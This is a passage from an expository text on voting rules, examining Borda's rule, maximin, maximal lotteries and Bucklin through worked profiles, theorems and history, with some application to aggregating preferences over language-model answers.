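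Suppose a source gets 10, 6 and 0 units of satisfaction from three alternatives, x, y and z, and an observer does not know which alternative gives which amount. If the source ranks z between x and y, the difference in satisfaction between x and y must be 10. If z is below both, the difference is 4, and if z is above both, it is 6. The same comparison holds for any other three amounts, so on average the difference is larger when z lies in between. Maskin shows that this is the only inference about strength of preference that the observer can draw without knowing more about the alternatives.

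He therefore proposes modified independence of irrelevant alternatives, or MIIA. Under MIIA, the group's ranking of x and y may depend only on how each source ranks x against y and how many alternatives the source places between them. Plurality violates MIIA in the Trump example because the voters who moved Rubio never ranked him between the other two. Borda satisfies it because the difference between the points a source gives to x and y depends only on how many places apart they are.

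Maskin's theorem says that Borda's is the only rule for ranking alternatives that satisfies MIIA together with six much weaker conditions. The rule must:

- accept any combination of rankings;
- treat all sources alike;
- treat all alternatives alike;
- respond positively when an alternative gains support;
- change continuously, without sudden jumps, as the proportions of sources change;
- keep the same alternative on top when groups that all produce the same strict ranking merge.

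The last of these, ranking consistency, is much weaker than Young's axiom, and even Kemeny's rule satisfies it. Most voting rules in use meet all six conditions, so MIIA is the main condition that distinguishes Borda from other rules.

One part of the proof starts with a third of the sources holding each of the rankings x y z, z x y and y z x. If the group put x above y, then by symmetry it would also have to put y above z and z above x, which is a cycle, so x and y must tie. The first two rankings both put x one place above y, and MIIA requires the rule to treat them alike, so x and y tie whenever the combined share of those two rankings is two thirds. If their share is higher, x goes above y, and if it is lower, y goes above x. This is Borda's rule, in which two sources that place x one place above y balance one source that places y two places above x.

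This two-for-one rate is a weak point in the argument from strength of preference. Maskin's observer can infer that a two-place gap reflects a stronger preference on average than a one-place gap, but not that it is twice as strong. The exact rate comes from requiring symmetry and transitivity. Maskin acknowledges that none of his axioms mentions comparisons between people and that the rate follows only from combining them.

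His proof also assumes a continuum of voters, and he left open whether the result holds for finite groups. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, show that it does if continuity is replaced with a condition that small changes in voters' preferences shouldn't affect the outcome too much.

With three alternatives, some rules other than Borda satisfy MIIA and other sensible conditions, as *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) shows. With four or more, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) proves that a rule that accepts all rankings, treats all sources equally and all alternatives equally, and satisfies MIIA must be Borda, reversed Borda, or a permanent tie. Requiring the group to respect unanimous preferences leaves only Borda. This result does not require ranking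 consistency, so the case for Borda now depends almost entirely on whether the number of alternatives between x and y should affect how the group ranks them.

### Condorcet winners and outright majorities

In the thirteen-source profile, C beats every rival head-to-head, but Borda's rule elects B. B and C each get 7 points against A. C gets 7 points against B, and B gets 6 against C. But B gets 10 points against D while C gets only 7, so B finishes two points ahead of C overall. If D, which has the lowest Borda score of the four, withdrew, C would win with 14 points to B's 13 and A's 12.

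This can happen even if preferences are single-peaked. For example, eleven neighbours live along a road, one at each kilometre from 0 to 10, and each wants a bus stop as close as possible. A stop at 5.25 km beats one at 6.25 km by 6 votes to 5. If sites at 8.25 km and 10.25 km are added, the Borda scores are 21 for the site at 5.25 km, 22 for 6.25 km, 17 for 8.25 km and 6 for 10.25 km. The site at 6.25 km now wins because it is closer to both new sites, so some neighbours rank it above a new site that they prefer to the one at 5.25 km. Condorcet similarly objected to Borda's rule, arguing that a rule that relies on irrelevant comparisons is bound to make mistakes.

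Under Borda's rule, a majority's first choice can also lose. In Maskin's example of preference strength, 55 of the 100 sources rank y first, but x wins. The majority can be much larger when there are more alternatives. Suppose there are ten, and 89 of 100 sources rank y first and x second, while the other 11 rank x first and y last. Then y gets 89 × 9 = 801 points, while x gets 89 × 8 + 11 × 9 = 811 and wins. In general, with m alternatives, the first choice of any majority smaller than (m − 1)/m of the sources can lose. This bound is two thirds for three alternatives and 90% for ten.

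Someone who accepts Maskin's reasoning could defend this result because the 89 appear to prefer y to x only slightly, while the 11 appear to prefer x to y very strongly. But the strength of the 11's preference is inferred from the eight other alternatives they placed between x and y. That inference is reasonable if the eight are varied options that the 11 honestly find better than y, but not if they are all minor variations on x.

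### Clones

Clones are near-duplicates that every source ranks next to one another. Suppose three sources prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. A wins by 3 to 2. Then somebody adds B′, a copy of B that everyone considers slightly worse:

| Number of sources | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | B′ |
| 2 | B | B′ | A |

A now has 6 points, B has 7 and B′ has 2, so B wins. All five sources rank B above its copy B′, which earns B five points, but only three rank A above B′, which earns A three. A is still the first choice of a majority and beats each of the others by 3 to 2.

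Overturning a larger majority only takes more copies. If 90 of 100 sources prefer A to B, nine inferior copies of B give B 910 points to A's 900. Only unanimous support protects A completely. A's supporters could add copies of their own, and the result would then depend on who had added more. Plurality has the opposite problem, because a copy of B can only take first places away from B.

Maskin's claim that MIIA prevents spoilers is compatible with this, because he defines a spoiler as a third candidate who moves from the bottom of everyone's ranking to the top of some people's, and so never lies between the other two. B′ does lie between B and A for two of the sources, so Borda's rule treats those sources as preferring B to A more strongly. The observer in Maskin's argument would not draw this conclusion if he knew that B′ was a copy of B. Maskin answers that a society may choose its voting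 rule before it knows what the alternatives will be, and so can't tell them apart. This assumption is fair for a constitution, but much less convincing for someone who already has the list of alternatives and can see the duplicates.

Clones can arise without anyone trying to cheat. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models generating candidate answers often produce the same answer in many wordings, and that how often an answer appears depends partly on how the developers sampled and filtered the answers.

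### Condorcet losers

Borda's rule never elects a Condorcet loser. An alternative that loses every head-to-head contest has a negative margin in each, so its margins add up to less than zero and its Borda score is below average. A, for example, has 18 points, against an average of 19.5. Some other alternative must then have an above-average score. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner such as C always scores above average, so it may not win under Borda's rule but can never be ranked last.

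No other scoring rule guarantees that a Condorcet loser never wins. With unequal gaps between places, there is always some profile in which every head-to-head contest is a tie but one alternative has the highest score. If that profile is repeated many times and a single source who ranks the leader last is added, the leader loses every contest by one vote but keeps the highest score, because one ranking is too little to overcome its lead. For example, plurality elects A, a Condorcet loser, in the thirteen-source profile.

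Borda never elects a Condorcet loser, which is a strong reason to choose it over other scoring rules. Copeland, Kemeny and ranked pairs never elect one either, so this is not much of a reason to prefer Borda to them.

### Compromise or blandness

Supporters of Borda's rule say it finds alternatives that most people can accept. Halpern and colleagues say it favours broad acceptability over deep support, and so ranks polarising options lower. They also give the standard criticism that this helps bland options against distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The argument extends to language models because the usual way of training a reward model approximates Borda's rule.

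Suppose 51 sources have the ranking A B C and 49 have C B A. The Borda scores are 102 for A, 100 for B and 98 for C, so A wins narrowly and the compromise doesn't. Now add D, which everyone ranks just below B:

| Number of sources | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | A | B | D | C |
| 49 | C | B | D | A |

B now wins easily, with 200 points to A's 153, C's 147 and D's 100. This result makes good sense if the sources are neighbours deciding what to do with a shared plot of land. Everyone gets their second choice, so nobody has to live with their last. The result is less attractive if the sources are judges awarding a prize for original fiction, because no judge thinks B is the best book.

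In both cases, though, B wins only because D is on the list. D is a clone of B under the usual definition, since every source ranks the two next to each other. D might be a separate, less appealing compromise or a copy of B with a few words changed, and the rankings would look the same either way. The feature of Borda's rule that lets it find compromises therefore also lets clones win elections.

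Borda's rule also does not always choose the least divisive option. In the thirteen-source profile, C is the only alternative that nobody ranks last, while B is first for five sources and last for one. Borda's rule ranks B above C because B's average place is 2.23, compared with 2.38 for C. Veto, which elects C, is a more direct way to avoid anyone's worst outcome.

Borda is easiest to justify when the list of alternatives is fixed in advance, covers the range of options fairly evenly, and contains few near-duplicates. A large gap between two alternatives in a ranking then probably reflects a strong preference, provided that sources are not exaggerating their dislike of a rival to deny it points. When anyone can add alternatives, or when a machine generates them, the size of the gap may depend more on which alternatives are listed than on how strong the source's preference is.

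## Maximin

Under maximin, an alternative's score is the number of sources that prefer it in its weakest head-to-head contest. The score of x is the smallest value of N(x, y) over every other alternative y, which is the smallest entry in x's row of the pairwise table. The alternative with the highest score wins.

The thirteen sources give these scores:

| | Support against each rival | Smallest |
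|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| B | 7, 6, 10 | 6 |
| C | 7, 7, 7 | **7** |
| D | 7, 3, 6 | 3 |

C wins and is also the Condorcet winner. With complete rankings, a Condorcet winner always wins under maximin. In each contest, more than half of the sources prefer it, so its score is above n/2. Every other alternative loses to it, so each of them scores below n/2.

Maximin is less convincing as a way of ranking the other alternatives. It ties A with B and puts D below A, although A is the Condorcet loser and so loses to both. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* examines a refinement, *leximin*, which breaks such ties by comparing the alternatives' second-weakest contests. Here that puts B ahead of A, by 7 to 6, but still leaves D last.

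### How hard a winner is to overturn

The rule is also called minimax, or Simpson–Kramer after papers by Paul Simpson in 1969 and Gerald Kramer in 1977. Simpson and Kramer interpreted it in terms of stability. Suppose a group has adopted x and will replace it only if at least q sources prefer the same rival. Then x is safe if q is larger than the number of sources against it in its worst contest, which is n minus x's maximin score. The maximin winner is therefore the alternative that needs the smallest q to be safe. In the thirteen-source example, C needs a q of 7, which is a bare majority, while A and B need 8 and D needs 11.

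This reading is more useful when there is a cycle. In the nine-source example from the discussion of Kemeny's rule, A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Every alternative loses to some rival under simple majority, but A is unbeaten if a rival needs at least 6 votes to defeat it. The threshold would have to be 7 for B to be unbeaten and 8 for C.

If defeating an alternative requires the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the sources, where m is the number of alternatives, at least one alternative is always undefeated. Otherwise, some other alternative would defeat each one with that much support, and following these defeats would eventually lead to a cycle. A source with a consistent ranking can agree with at most k − 1 of the k steps in a cycle, so the average support for a step is at most (k − 1)/k. Since k is at most m, the steps cannot all have more than (m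 − 1)/m support.

Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, mention another reading, in which the maximin winner is the alternative closest to being a Condorcet winner, in the sense that it needs the fewest additional sources ranking it first to beat every rival. In the nine-source cycle, A needs two more, B needs four and C needs six.

### When some comparisons are missing

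Maximin can also score an alternative by its worst margin, or by the most votes against it in any contest it loses. With complete rankings, all three versions elect the same winners because the two counts for each pair add up to n. When some sources express no preference between some alternatives, each version can elect a different winner.

Suppose 22 annotators each compare one pair of chatbot answers. A beats B by 4 to 3, B beats C by 3 to 1, and C beats A by 7 to 4.

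| | Smallest support | Worst margin | Most votes against in a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **4** | −3 | 7 |
| B | 3 | **−1** | 4 |
| C | 1 | −2 | **3** |

The support version elects A, mostly because annotators compared A more often than the others. This version can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. If A beats B by 10 to 9 and C by 2 to 1, while B beats C by 10 to 0, A's smallest support is 2 and B's is 9, so B wins.

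Counting only defeats elects C in the table. If one more annotator submits the full ranking C B A, A and B tie at 4–4 and B's win over C shrinks to 3–2. B then has no defeats and wins, so adding a ranking with C first has made C lose. Holliday and Pacuit use a similar example to argue for margins. This can't happen with margins, because a new source that ranks C first adds 1 to each of C's margins and can't improve any other alternative's worst margin by more than 1.

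The margins version still treats a 1–0 defeat like a 501–500 defeat, which is questionable if annotators compared one pair once and another about a thousand times. An alternative is to consider how the missing answers might turn out and choose the option with the smallest possible regret.

### Electing a Condorcet loser

Maximin's main failure comes from looking at only one contest per alternative. Consider these nine sources:

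| Number of sources | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | D | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 1 | D | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B | D |
| 1 | D | C | A | B |

Leaving D aside, three sources have the order A B C, three have B C A and three have C A B. Four sources rank D first and five rank it last. This gives the following pairwise table:

| | over A | over B | over C | over D | Smallest |
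|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 3 | – | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 3 | – | 5 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | – | **4** |

D loses to every rival and is the last choice of a majority. It still wins under maximin because its defeats are all 5–4, while A, B and C each lose once by 6–3. Borda's rule gives A, B and C 14 points each and D 12.

Whether D is a reasonable choice depends on what the group needs. If the group replaces its current choice whenever 6 of the 9 sources prefer a rival, D is the only stable option, since C would replace A, B would replace C, and A would replace B. A group that finds every change expensive might therefore accept D. But if the group wants the best of the four, D's stability is a poor reason to elect it, because it comes from the cycle among the other three and not from any support for D.

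Maximin cannot elect a Condorcet loser when there are only three alternatives. If one alternative loses to both of the others, then either one of those two beats the other and is the Condorcet winner, or they tie and neither has lost a contest. In both cases, at least one of the two has a higher score than the Condorcet loser.

### Clones and reversed rankings

Every source in the nine-source example ranks A, B and C next to one another, so they could be three wordings of the same answer. If A were the only one of the three on the list, it would beat D by 5 to 4. Adding B and C makes D win under maximin. Near-duplicates can therefore make the answer they copy lose, while under Borda's rule they can help it win.

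Under maximin, adding copies of an alternative A never helps it win. The other alternatives have the same support against a copy as they already had against A, so their scores don't change. A faces one more pairwise contest, which can lower its score but not raise it. The copies do harm only if they form a cycle among themselves, which takes at least three of them. Otherwise at least one copy loses to none of the others, and it does as well as A would have done alone.

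Halpern and colleagues note that annotators may have slight, idiosyncratic preferences between near-duplicate answers. If these preferences are close to coin tosses, a cycle with 6–3 majorities is quite possible on a panel of nine. With 1,000 annotators, the split between two copies would usually be within about 30 votes of 500–500, so the cycle would matter only if the contest against D was also very close. This problem therefore mainly affects small panels.

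The example with nine sources also shows that maximin violates reversal symmetry, which requires that a sole winner not win again when every source's ranking is reversed. In the reversed profile, five sources rank D first, so D beats every rival by 5 to 4 and wins again. Maximin therefore selects D as the best alternative and, when the rankings are reversed, also as the worst.

### The no-show paradox

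A no-show paradox occurs when a source would get a better result by staying at home than by submitting its honest ranking. Here is an example with six sources:

| Number of sources | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B | D |
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 1 | D | C | A | B |

B and C tie with a score of 2, and A and D each have 1. Suppose the group breaks the tie in favour of B. A seventh source is then added, with the ranking A B C D. C's weakest contest was against D, and the new source ranks C above D, so C's score rises to 3. B's weakest contest was against A, and the new source ranks A above B, so B's score stays at 2. C now wins, although the new source ranks B above C.

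Suppose the group breaks the tie in favour of C instead. If the seventh source has the ranking D C B A, its vote raises B's score to 3 and makes B win, although it prefers C. The paradox can therefore occur whichever way the group breaks the tie. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, prove that no method of choosing among maximin winners avoids the paradox once there are four alternatives and seven sources. Some method does avoid it with four alternatives and at most six sources.

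Hervé Moulin proved in *Condorcet's Principle Implies the No Show Paradox* (1988) that every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is open to the no-show paradox. His proof required at least four alternatives and 25 sources. Brandt and colleagues reduced the number of sources to 12 and showed that it can go no lower. They used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. For four alternatives and up to 11 sources, it found a rule that elects Condorcet winners and avoids the paradox. The rule is a table with 1,204,215 entries, and it picks a maximin winner in 99.8% of them.

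Maximin rules out the worst versions of the paradox. A source that ranks an alternative first cannot turn it from a winner into a loser, for the reason given above for margins. Nor can a source that ranks an alternative last turn it from a loser into a winner, because its vote lowers each of that alternative's margins by 1 and lowers no other alternative's worst margin by more than 1.

With three alternatives, these two guarantees rule out the paradox, as long as the group always breaks ties in the same order. Suppose a new source ranks the alternatives x y z. If x was winning, it still wins. If y was winning, z can't replace it. If z was winning, no change could be worse for the source. With four alternatives, the winner can change from the source's second choice to its third, as in the example.

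Both guarantees assume that the source puts one alternative alone in first or last place. *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* proves that if sources may declare ties and there are at least four alternatives, every Condorcet rule sometimes lets a first-place vote hurt an alternative and a last-place vote help one. Under maximin, this can happen only when the alternative shares first or last place. For instance, a source that ranks A and B joint first does not improve A's result against B. If that is A's worst contest, a third alternative may overtake A.

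### The case for maximin with three alternatives

The failures described so far (electing a Condorcet loser, harm from clones, the same winner after reversal, and the no-show paradox) all need at least four alternatives. With three, Holliday and Pacuit give maximin a justification like the one May gave majority voting. They keep May's equal treatment of sources and of alternatives. They also require that if one source moves a winner from last place to first, it becomes the only winner. Then they add four conditions:

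- Adding a source that ranks a winner first does not make it lose (positive involvement).
- Suppose a would be the only winner without b and beats b head to head. Adding b must not make a lose unless b itself wins (near immunity to spoilers).
- Doubling the number of sources with each ranking does not make a winner lose.
- Adding six sources, one with each possible ranking, does not make a winner lose.

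They prove that with three alternatives, any rule meeting these conditions must choose from the maximin winners. The conditions don't specify how to break ties, but ties become rare as the number of sources grows.

The nine-source cycle in which A beats B by 3 votes, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 1 illustrates the main step of the proof. Maximin elects A. Suppose another rule that meets the conditions elected C. If four sources with the ranking C B A are added, B beats both A and C by 1 vote. Positive involvement requires C to keep winning, but B is now the Condorcet winner, and Holliday and Pacuit have already shown that their conditions force a rule to elect Condorcet winners. The rule therefore cannot elect C. If it elected B, adding two sources with the ranking B A C would make A the Condorcet winner and lead to the same contradiction, so the rule must elect A. Some other cycles need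 a longer argument that also uses the remaining conditions.

*Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* reaches a similar result using the no-show paradox. With three alternatives, a rule that elects Condorcet winners, avoids the paradox and gives the same result when every source is doubled must choose from among the maximin winners. Requiring continuity as well leaves only maximin, because continuity rules out tie-breaking. Maximin is also much older than Simpson and Kramer's work. For three alternatives, Condorcet proposed resolving a cycle by keeping the two largest majorities, which elects the alternative with the smallest defeat.

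With only three alternatives, these theorems support Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs as much as maximin, because all three rules always elect the same winners. The theorems also don't settle the dispute between maximin and Borda's rule. Borda's rule meets all of Holliday and Pacuit's conditions except near immunity to spoilers, and Holliday and Pacuit leave open whether their conditions are better than Maskin's. In the thirteen-source example, D's presence changes Borda's winner from C to B, although C beats D. This is a reason to prefer maximin for someone who thinks a losing alternative should not affect the result, but not for someone who accepts Maskin's argument about strength of preference.

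With more than three alternatives, maximin still meets all of Holliday and Pacuit's conditions, but it can also elect a Condorcet loser. One possible fix is to first remove every alternative outside the smallest group whose members all beat every alternative outside it. This would remove D in the nine-source example, but the resulting rule violates positive involvement. Holliday and Pacuit show that with four alternatives, any rule that has maximin's main good properties and uses only the directions and relative sizes of the margins must sometimes elect a Condorcet loser.

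The simplest way to avoid these problems is to limit the number of alternatives. In 2024, Edward Foley and Eric Maskin proposed that American general elections have three candidates and use maximin to choose the winner. To do the same, a panel choosing among twenty machine-generated answers would first need a fair way to narrow them to three, which maximin does not provide.

### Maximal lotteries

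The nine sources elect D because maximin must name a single alternative, and A, B and C each have a rival that beats them by 3 votes. If the group may choose at random, it can do better. A lottery gives each alternative a chance of winning, and its margin against a rival is the average of the alternatives' margins, weighted by those chances. For the nine sources, the margins are:

| | against A | against B | against C | against D | Worst |
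|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 0 | 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| D for certain | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| One third each for A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

A maximal lottery is one whose worst margin is as large as possible, so choosing one applies the maximin rule to lotteries instead of single alternatives. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984, and describes these lotteries as probabilistic Condorcet winners.

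Pairwise margins define a game in which two players each pick an alternative, and the first receives from the second the margin of the first player's pick over the second player's. Neither player has an advantage, so by John von Neumann's minimax theorem each can choose at random in a way that does not lose on average, whatever the other picks. There is therefore always a lottery over the alternatives that no alternative beats on average, even when every alternative loses to another. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds such a lottery efficiently.

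In the nine-source example, the only solution gives A, B and C equal chances. A lottery that gives D any chance loses on average to this equal lottery. If A, B and C have unequal chances, at least one of them beats the lottery. For instance, C beats it if A is more likely than B. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) notes that the maximal lottery is unique when the number of sources is odd and their rankings have no ties.

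In less symmetrical cases, the chances don't simply follow the maximin scores. When A beats B by 3, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 1, the maximal lottery gives A 5/9, B 1/9 and C 3/9. C has the worst defeat of the three but gets a larger chance than B because it beats A, the most likely winner.

Randomising also solves the clone problem. If A, B and C are versions of one answer, that answer is certain to win, just as it would be if only A faced D. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) lists this as a property of maximal lotteries, along with electing Condorcet winners and a form of consistency between groups.

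The earlier example, which merged a six-source cycle with three other sources, ruled out that last combination for rules that treat everyone alike and choose alternatives directly. With lotteries, the six sources yield equal chances for A, B and C, while the three yield A for certain. Because these lotteries differ, the groups have no shared choice for the merged group to keep.

The drawback is that chance decides between A, B and C, which may be hard to defend to people who wanted a different one. This is less of a problem for a language model that already samples its answers at random. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a training objective whose solution is a maximal lottery.

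### The egalitarian maximin

In moral philosophy and economics, "maximin" usually means the principle, associated with John Rawls, of choosing the option under which the worst-off person or group does best. Both maximise a minimum, but the voting rule takes the minimum over rival alternatives, while the egalitarian principle takes it over people.

The maximin voting rule and the egalitarian principle can disagree even with only two options, as in the earlier choice between a car park and a playground. Suppose the playground would give all thirteen neighbours a well-being of 5, while the car park would give seven of them 6 and the other six 2. The voting rule chooses the car park, but the egalitarian principle chooses the playground, because the worst-off neighbour has 5 there instead of 2.

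The egalitarian maximin principle requires comparing well-being between people, unlike the maximin voting rule. "Maximin" has the egalitarian sense when it describes a method for training language models on human feedback that is meant to protect the worst-off group.

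## Bucklin

Bucklin's rule elects the first alternative to reach a majority as one counts down the rankings. If more than half of the sources rank the same alternative first, that alternative wins. Otherwise the rule adds second places, then third places, and so on, until some alternative's count passes half the number of sources.

A majority of thirteen sources is seven. The counts for the thirteen-source example are:

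| | First place | Top two | Top three | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| D | 0 | **8** | 8 | **2** |

A leads the first round with 6, one short of a majority. In the second round D goes from 0 to 8 while the others each have 6, so D wins. No source ranks D first, and five rank it last. D also loses head to head to B by 10 to 3 and to C by 7 to 6.

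In round k, each candidate's count is its k-approval score. Bucklin is still not a positional scoring rule, because the round in which counting stops depends on the voters' rankings.

### Two forms of the rule

When several alternatives pass half in the same round, the one with the highest count wins under the full form of the rule, while all of them win under a simplified form. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) and *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences* (2020) both use the simplified form.

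The difference matters in the nine-source cycle, where four sources have the ranking A B C, three have B C A and two have C A B. No alternative has a majority of first places. In the second round A has 6, B has 7 and C has 5, so all three have a majority. The simplified form declares a three-way tie, while the full form elects B. However, A beats B by 6 to 3 and wins under Kemeny, ranked pairs and maximin.

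With three alternatives, being in a source's top two means not being last. So if no alternative has a majority of first places, the full form elects the alternative with the fewest last places, as veto does.

### Median rank

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) defines the full form by median rank instead of rounds. The alternative with the best median rank wins, and ties go to the one that the most sources place at that rank or higher. This is equivalent to counting in rounds, because an alternative's count first passes half in the round that matches its median rank. With an even number of sources there are two middle ranks, and Bucklin uses the worse one. For example, if four sources rank an alternative first, second, third and fourth, its count passes half in the third round.

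D has the best median rank of the four alternatives but the worst average rank, and so the lowest Borda score. Its median rank depends on eight sources ranking it second, and isn't affected by how far down the other five put it. Polat (2013), in *Median Rule and Majoritarian Compromise*, reports an argument by Gilbert Bassett and Joseph Persky that this makes the median more robust than Borda's rule, because a few sources with unusual preferences can't drag an alternative down. That robustness is a good reason to use the median if the five sources are careless or exaggerating, but if they are neighbours who would hate to live next to D, how low they rank it should probably count.

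### Majoritarian compromise and fallback bargaining

The economist Murat Sertel proposed a close relative, the majoritarian compromise, in 1986. It works like the full form of Bucklin but counts half of the sources as a majority. With an odd number of sources, no candidate can have the support of exactly half, so the two rules are identical. With an even number, they can give very different results. If two sources have the rankings A B C and C B A, the majoritarian compromise stops in the first round with a tie between A and C, while Bucklin continues to a second round and elects B.

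Diss, Gassi and Moyouwou (2022), in *Social acceptability and the majoritarian compromise rule*, examine whether its winners are broadly acceptable, meaning that at least as many sources put the winner in the top half of their rankings as in the bottom half. They prove that this always holds when the number of alternatives is even. When it is odd, the middle place belongs to neither half, and the guarantee fails once there are enough sources. For m alternatives, it holds only up to m + 2 sources if their number is odd, and up to 2m + 2 if it is even. Here is a failure with nine sources:

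| Number of sources | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

C wins in the second round with 7 votes, although only one of the nine sources ranks it first and two rank it last. This seems a mild failure, since the other six rank C in the middle.

In Brams and Kilgour's *Fallback Bargaining*, the bargainers also start from their first choices and accept one more alternative each round, but they continue until everyone agrees. Any other quota is possible too. For the thirteen sources, breaking ties by the highest count, the winner depends on the quota as follows:

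| Number of sources that must agree | Winner |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | A |
| 7 or 8 | D |
| 9 to 13 | C |

C wins under unanimity because no source ranks it last. De Clippel and Eliaz (2009) list other names for the unanimous version, including "Rawlsian arbitration rule". The rule applies the egalitarian maximin principle to ranks by choosing the alternative whose worst rank from any source is highest. Using it to protect the worst-off source assumes that a third choice is about as bad for one source as for another.

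The best argument for a bare-majority quota is that a higher one would sometimes reject the first choice of a majority. Suppose the quota is 8, seven of the thirteen sources rank x first, and the other six rank it last. If everyone ranks y first or second, y wins in the second round.

### Why a second choice can hurt a first

Sources may list only some of the alternatives. Brams and Sanver (2006) propose fallback voting for this case in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*. Voters rank only the alternatives they approve of, as Kamwa explains in *On Two Voting systems that combine approval and preferences*. The counting proceeds as in Bucklin. If no alternative has a majority once every list has been counted in full, the one on the most lists wins, according to Electowiki's *Fallback voting*.

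This gives sources a reason to submit short lists. For example, if everyone submits a full ranking, D wins, which is the second choice of the two sources with the ranking C D B A. If these two list only C, D's count in the second round falls from 8 to 6 and no alternative has a majority. In the third round C has 13 and B has 10, so C, their first choice, wins.

The five sources with the ranking B D C A can do the same. If they list only B and everyone else submits a full ranking, B wins in the third round with 12 votes. But if all thirteen sources list only their favourites, no alternative reaches a majority and A wins with 6 votes, as it does under plurality. Seven of the thirteen rank A last and would have been better off if everyone had submitted full rankings.

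Douglas Woodall used the name later-no-harm for the condition that adding a lower choice to a ballot must never hurt a higher one. Instant runoff satisfies it because it counts a ballot's second choice only after eliminating the first. Bucklin violates it because when it adds the second choice, the first is still in the race and both count equally.

Whether a rule should satisfy later-no-harm is disputed. The philosopher Michael Dummett called the criterion "quite unreasonable". A rule that favours compromises must sometimes let a source's second choice overtake its first, as both Bucklin and Borda's rule do. Later-no-harm is also incompatible with always electing a Condorcet winner, unless the rule leaves many ties unresolved. Bucklin is therefore not unusual in violating it, but the violation is a practical problem if it makes people stop listing their second choices.

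### Bucklin in American cities

Condorcet proposed a rule of this kind in 1793, and the Republic of Geneva reportedly used it soon afterwards. The rule is now named after James W. Bucklin, who chaired the convention that wrote a new charter for Grand Junction, Colorado. In *The Grand Junction Plan of City Government and Its Results*, Bucklin (1911) blamed state legislatures for the poor government of American cities. He also wanted an electoral system that would destroy political machines and stop minorities from electing officials. A report in The Public (1909) described his preferential ballot as the most distinctive feature of the plan. The ballot replaced both primaries and second elections with a single vote.

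According to News From The States, Grand Junction first used the system in November 1909. Westword reports that six candidates ran for mayor and none came close to a majority of first choices. Thomas Todd, a Socialist, was third on first choices but won after the city added second and third choices. The result appalled the system's critics, although the rule is meant to let a candidate with broader support beat the early leader. First-choice totals alone can't show whether Todd would have beaten the other candidates head to head.

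More than sixty other cities adopted the system, including Denver, San Francisco and Cleveland. In a 1912 editorial that the Denver Public Library quotes, city council member John McGauran told voters that their second choice was the man they would prefer if their first choice failed to get a majority of first-choice votes. This was accurate but omitted that a vote for the second choice could then help defeat the first.

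Many voters seem to have worked this out. In Cleveland's 1921 election, 72% marked only a first choice for mayor. Only the other 28% could add to a candidate's count after the first round, so a candidate with less than 22% of first choices could not have reached a majority. This would have ruled out a compromise candidate like D, who had no first places. It is unclear how many of the 72% were protecting their favourite, since some may have had no second choice or not bothered to mark one.

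An obvious remedy is to require voters to rank several candidates. Oklahoma did this in a variant of Bucklin for its primaries, but the state's courts struck it down because it threw out the ballots of people who had ranked only one. Minnesota's supreme court had rejected Bucklin in 1915 because some voters' additional choices could count against other voters' single choice. The remaining places that used Bucklin repealed it, and no American city uses it now.

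### What Bucklin guarantees

If a majority ranks the same alternative first, it wins in the first round. Borda's rule lacks this guarantee.

The guarantee extends to groups of alternatives. Suppose a majority of sources rank some set of k alternatives above all the others, though not necessarily in the same order. During the first k rounds, these sources add nothing to the count of any alternative outside the set, so no such alternative can reach a majority. Every alternative in the set has a majority by round k, so the winner comes from the set. In the nine-source example where maximin elects D, five sources rank A, B and C above D, so Bucklin cannot elect D. A and C tie with 5 each in the second round.

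Raising the winner in a source's ranking, while keeping the others in the same order, never makes it lose. In each round, its count cannot fall and the others' counts cannot rise. *The majoritarian compromise is majoritarian-optimal and subgame-perfect implementable* (Yilmaz and Sertel, 1999) shows that the majoritarian compromise fails a stricter condition called Maskin monotonicity, which requires a winner to keep winning as long as no source lowers it relative to any other alternative, even if the sources reorder the rest. Bucklin fails it too. If two of the four sources with the ranking A C B D change to B A C D, B has 7 first places and wins in the first round instead of D, although every source still ranks D exactly where it did before.

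### Where it fails

D's victory over C, the Condorcet winner, shows that Bucklin does not always elect Condorcet winners. It can even elect a Condorcet loser. Polat gives an example with seven sources and five alternatives:

| Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | B | C | D |
| B | X | A | C | D |
| C | X | A | B | D |
| D | X | A | B | C |
| A | C | B | D | X |
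| A | D | C | B | X |
| B | C | A | D | X |

X wins in the second round with 4, although A beats every other alternative and X loses to every other alternative by 4 to 3. However, only three sources rank X last. Bucklin never elects an alternative that a strict majority ranks last, and Yilmaz and Sertel prove the same for the majoritarian compromise.

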